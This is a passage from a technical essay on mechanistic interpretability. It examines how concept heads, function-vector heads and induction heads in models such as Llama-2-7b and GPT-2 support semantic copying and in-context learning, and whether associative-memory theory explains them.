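Concept heads seem to carry a meaning that isn't tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, recorded the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then often translated the first prompt's word instead, still into Chinese.

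The choice of Chinese as the output language appears to come from function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. Researchers can add this summary to another prompt to make the model perform the task there. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model gave the same word in English instead of Russian. The effect depended on the languages. Patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese didn't change the output to Italian.

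A simple sum shows how the two contributions could combine. Suppose that each word's output vector is the sum of one vector for its meaning and another for its language, all of length 1 and orthogonal. The concept heads write the meaning "dogs" and the function-vector heads write "English":

| Word | Logit from the meaning | Logit from the language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
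| chiens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| chats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the meaning with "cats" gives "cats" the highest score, and replacing the language with French does the same for "chiens", as in the patching experiments. The calculation only adds contributions, so a linear associative memory could perform it, provided something had already separated meaning from language.

The two roles overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had the highest function-vector score, although the correlation across all heads was weak. Removing function-vector heads also hurt performance on the translation and synonym tasks, as we would expect if the model needs information about both the word and the task.

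*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares function-vector and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, the paper takes a prompt with ten examples of a task and shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer show what to do. It then replaces the head's output with the head's average output over unshuffled prompts and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises.

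In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Because of this correlation, some of the heads removed in earlier experiments also carried function vectors, which explains why induction heads looked essential for learning from examples. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, and the advantage of function-vector heads grew with model size.

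The result makes sense for tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt. If the examples are "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", copying from them can't produce "Cairo" for Egypt. The simplified model wasn't meant to explain this kind of learning, and its success on exact copying gives little reason to think it does.

Feucht and colleagues distinguish concept heads from the *semantic induction heads* of Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), which encode syntactic and semantic relations between words. Semantic induction heads may fit the memory theory better than translation does. If a head attends to "France" and raises the logit of "Paris", its output matrix could store country–capital pairs instead of pairing each token with itself, as in the simplified model. Random embeddings would be enough, because the relation is the same in every text. The theory would still have to explain why the head attends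 to "France" at the right moment.

### Attention around the match

Induction heads also respond to positions near the match. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, examined attention scores before the softmax on repeated random sequences. In GPT-2 small, the scores were higher for positions close to the earlier occurrence of the current token than for distant ones, and higher after it than before it. The clearest induction head had a prefix-matching score of 0.96, so this pattern isn't limited to heads that match poorly.

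People show a similar bias when they recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall words that they studied close to it, especially those that came after. A standard model of this behaviour gives each moment a *context vector* that changes slowly as new words arrive. In its simplest form,

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector of the $i$th word and $\rho$ keeps the length of $t_i$ at 1. If the words are orthogonal and $\beta = 0.7$, the context vectors of neighbouring words have an inner product of about 0.71, and those two words apart have about 0.51. Looking up one moment therefore partly retrieves its neighbours. With $\beta = 1$ the contexts don't overlap, and the model recalls the list in its exact order.

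This model of human memory is also an associative memory, since it stores each word with its context by adding an outer product to a matrix. It adds these pairs while it processes the list, whereas in Bietti and colleagues' theory, training stores pairs in the weights and attention handles each new sequence.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia. For Pythia's strongest induction heads, the fitted values of $\beta$ were roughly in the 0.5 to 0.8 range found in people, after rising early in training. But the comparison concerns the shape of the attention scores, and the fitted model has four adjustable parameters and also fits some heads that aren't induction heads. Li and colleagues leave open whether larger transformers use a similar mechanism.

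The theory partly explains the forward bias. Suppose the previous-token head puts 80% of its attention on the token one step back and 15% on the token two steps back. The position right after a trigger then carries 0.8 of the trigger's mark, and the next position carries 0.15. With a match strength of 10, they score 8 and 1.5. No position before the trigger can carry its mark, because a token cannot attend to later ones. After the softmax, almost all the attention still goes to the position right after the trigger, so the bias is visible mainly in the raw scores.

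An imprecise previous-token head can't raise the score of a position just before the match. The alternative circuit in GPT-2, which copies the position of the earlier occurrence, could do so if neighbouring positions have similar vectors. As in fuzzy token matching, the cause would then be overlap between vectors that the theory assumes are orthogonal.

Attention to neighbouring positions can also be enough for copying. In an early version of their experiment, Şahin and colleagues penalized a model during training for attending to the position an induction head would attend to. The model's prefix-matching scores fell, but it could still repeat random sequences. It had learned to attend one position further on, where information about the preceding token was still available. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't copy.

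### How concept heads form

Some heads change from exact copying to more abstract functions during training. In OLMo-2-7b, several of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores before they had high concept copying scores, though Feucht and colleagues did not see this pattern clearly in Pythia. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that many function-vector heads start as induction heads, and that the reverse never happens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads.

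This order suggests that exact copying is a step toward semantic copying. If that step were necessary, the associative-memory account of induction heads would explain at least the first stage of semantic copying. Şahin and colleagues tested whether it is necessary by removing most of the reward for exact copying. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens and left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. The models still read these tokens as input.

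The change reduced copying, as intended. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the changed model with 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying wasn't due to having fewer tokens to learn from. By the end of training, only one of the changed model's 128 heads had ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

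Concept heads and function-vector heads formed anyway. The two models' concept copying scores fell off similarly from the strongest head to the weakest. A stricter version also left out near repeats, in which both tokens of a pair had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the corresponding tokens of an earlier pair. The table gives accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers the model can't copy. The examples in the prompts never contain the right answer.

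| Left out of the training loss | Share of tokens left out | All 34 tasks | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| Exact repeats of a pair | 31.7% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Exact and near repeats | 52.5% | 12.8% | 7.9% |

Translation improved slightly even when the model got no credit in training for predicting near repeats. This is some evidence that semantic copying doesn't develop from fuzzy token matching. However, all the translation scores are low, and the main results come from one training run per condition.

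The experiment shows that concept heads can form without the sudden formation of many strong induction heads first, so a theory of that event wouldn't necessarily explain concept heads. It doesn't show that concept heads form without any pressure to copy. When a word recurs after a different preceding token, it doesn't complete a repeated pair, so its first token still counts towards the loss. The model therefore still benefits from remembering which words a text has used. Some prefix matching also survived.

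No published study appears to derive the formation of concept heads from gradient descent, as Bietti and colleagues do for the induction head.

### Could an associative memory store words?

The algebra of the memory doesn't require its inputs to be tokens. Let $c(w)$ be the vector that a model has built at the last token of word $w$, and let $u(w)$ be a vector that later layers can turn into the word's tokens. A concept head's value and output matrices could then hold

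$$W_O W_V = \sum_w \alpha_w\, u(w)\, c(w)^\top .$$

If "chiens" and "dogs" have similar vectors $c(w)$, the head retrieves nearly the same meaning from either. The model then needs only a separate signal for the language.

These heads seem unlikely to store each word separately. Feucht and colleagues tested them on names of people and places, and a language model must be able to copy names it has never seen. That requires a general rule, such as a matrix that passes on the directions that carry meaning and discards the rest.

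Some evidence points to such a rule. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the value–output matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the result to the model's internal vectors for single words. They then tested analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China comes closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrices of token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of each combined matrix didn't reduce accuracy. What counts as similar therefore depends on which directions a head reads, as in the example with shared and distinguishing parts. The experiment concerns what the heads copy, so it doesn't show that their key-query matrices use the same directions.

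The matching step would also need to change. When the model reads "the" and is about to copy "windowpane", the concept head attends to "ane", the word's last token. For an induction-like match, that position would have to contain information about "the", which is three tokens back, but a previous-token head would supply only information about "p". The circuit would need a head that moves information from one word to the end of the next, however many tokens lie between them. Feucht and colleagues' experiments don't identify such a head.

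These changes extend the circuit and keep the stored pairs, but they all assume that the vectors $c(w)$ already have the right structure. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its theory, defining each answer's vector as the sum of a part for the task, a part for the particular word and some noise. Given this structure, a model can retrieve the task vector and add it to the word's vector. But the structure is part of the definition of the data, so the theory can't explain where a language model gets it.

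The interchangeability statistic of Im and colleagues comes closer, because they derive it from ordinary text and gradient descent. It could help with "glad" and "happy", but would help little with "dogs" and "chiens", which rarely follow the same words. It also links opposites and has no vector for a word of several tokens.

The theory still lacks a derivation of how training produces shared word representations. Such a derivation would have to show how a model combines several tokens into one vector, which probably requires feed-forward layers, and how words with the same meaning come to share directions even when they appear in different contexts. It also could not rely on the fixed embeddings that the original theory assumes.

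A modified trigger task could test how well a head can match different forms of a character using trained embeddings alone. Each character would have two forms with the same bigram statistics. For half the characters, a trigger could appear first in one form and later in the other, so the model would have to match the two. Each of the remaining characters would appear in only one form within any training sequence. If the trained head still matched their two forms in a test, it would have learned a general rule from the similarity of their embeddings. With frozen orthogonal embeddings, the head should fail on these characters, because it would not have stored their two forms as a pair.
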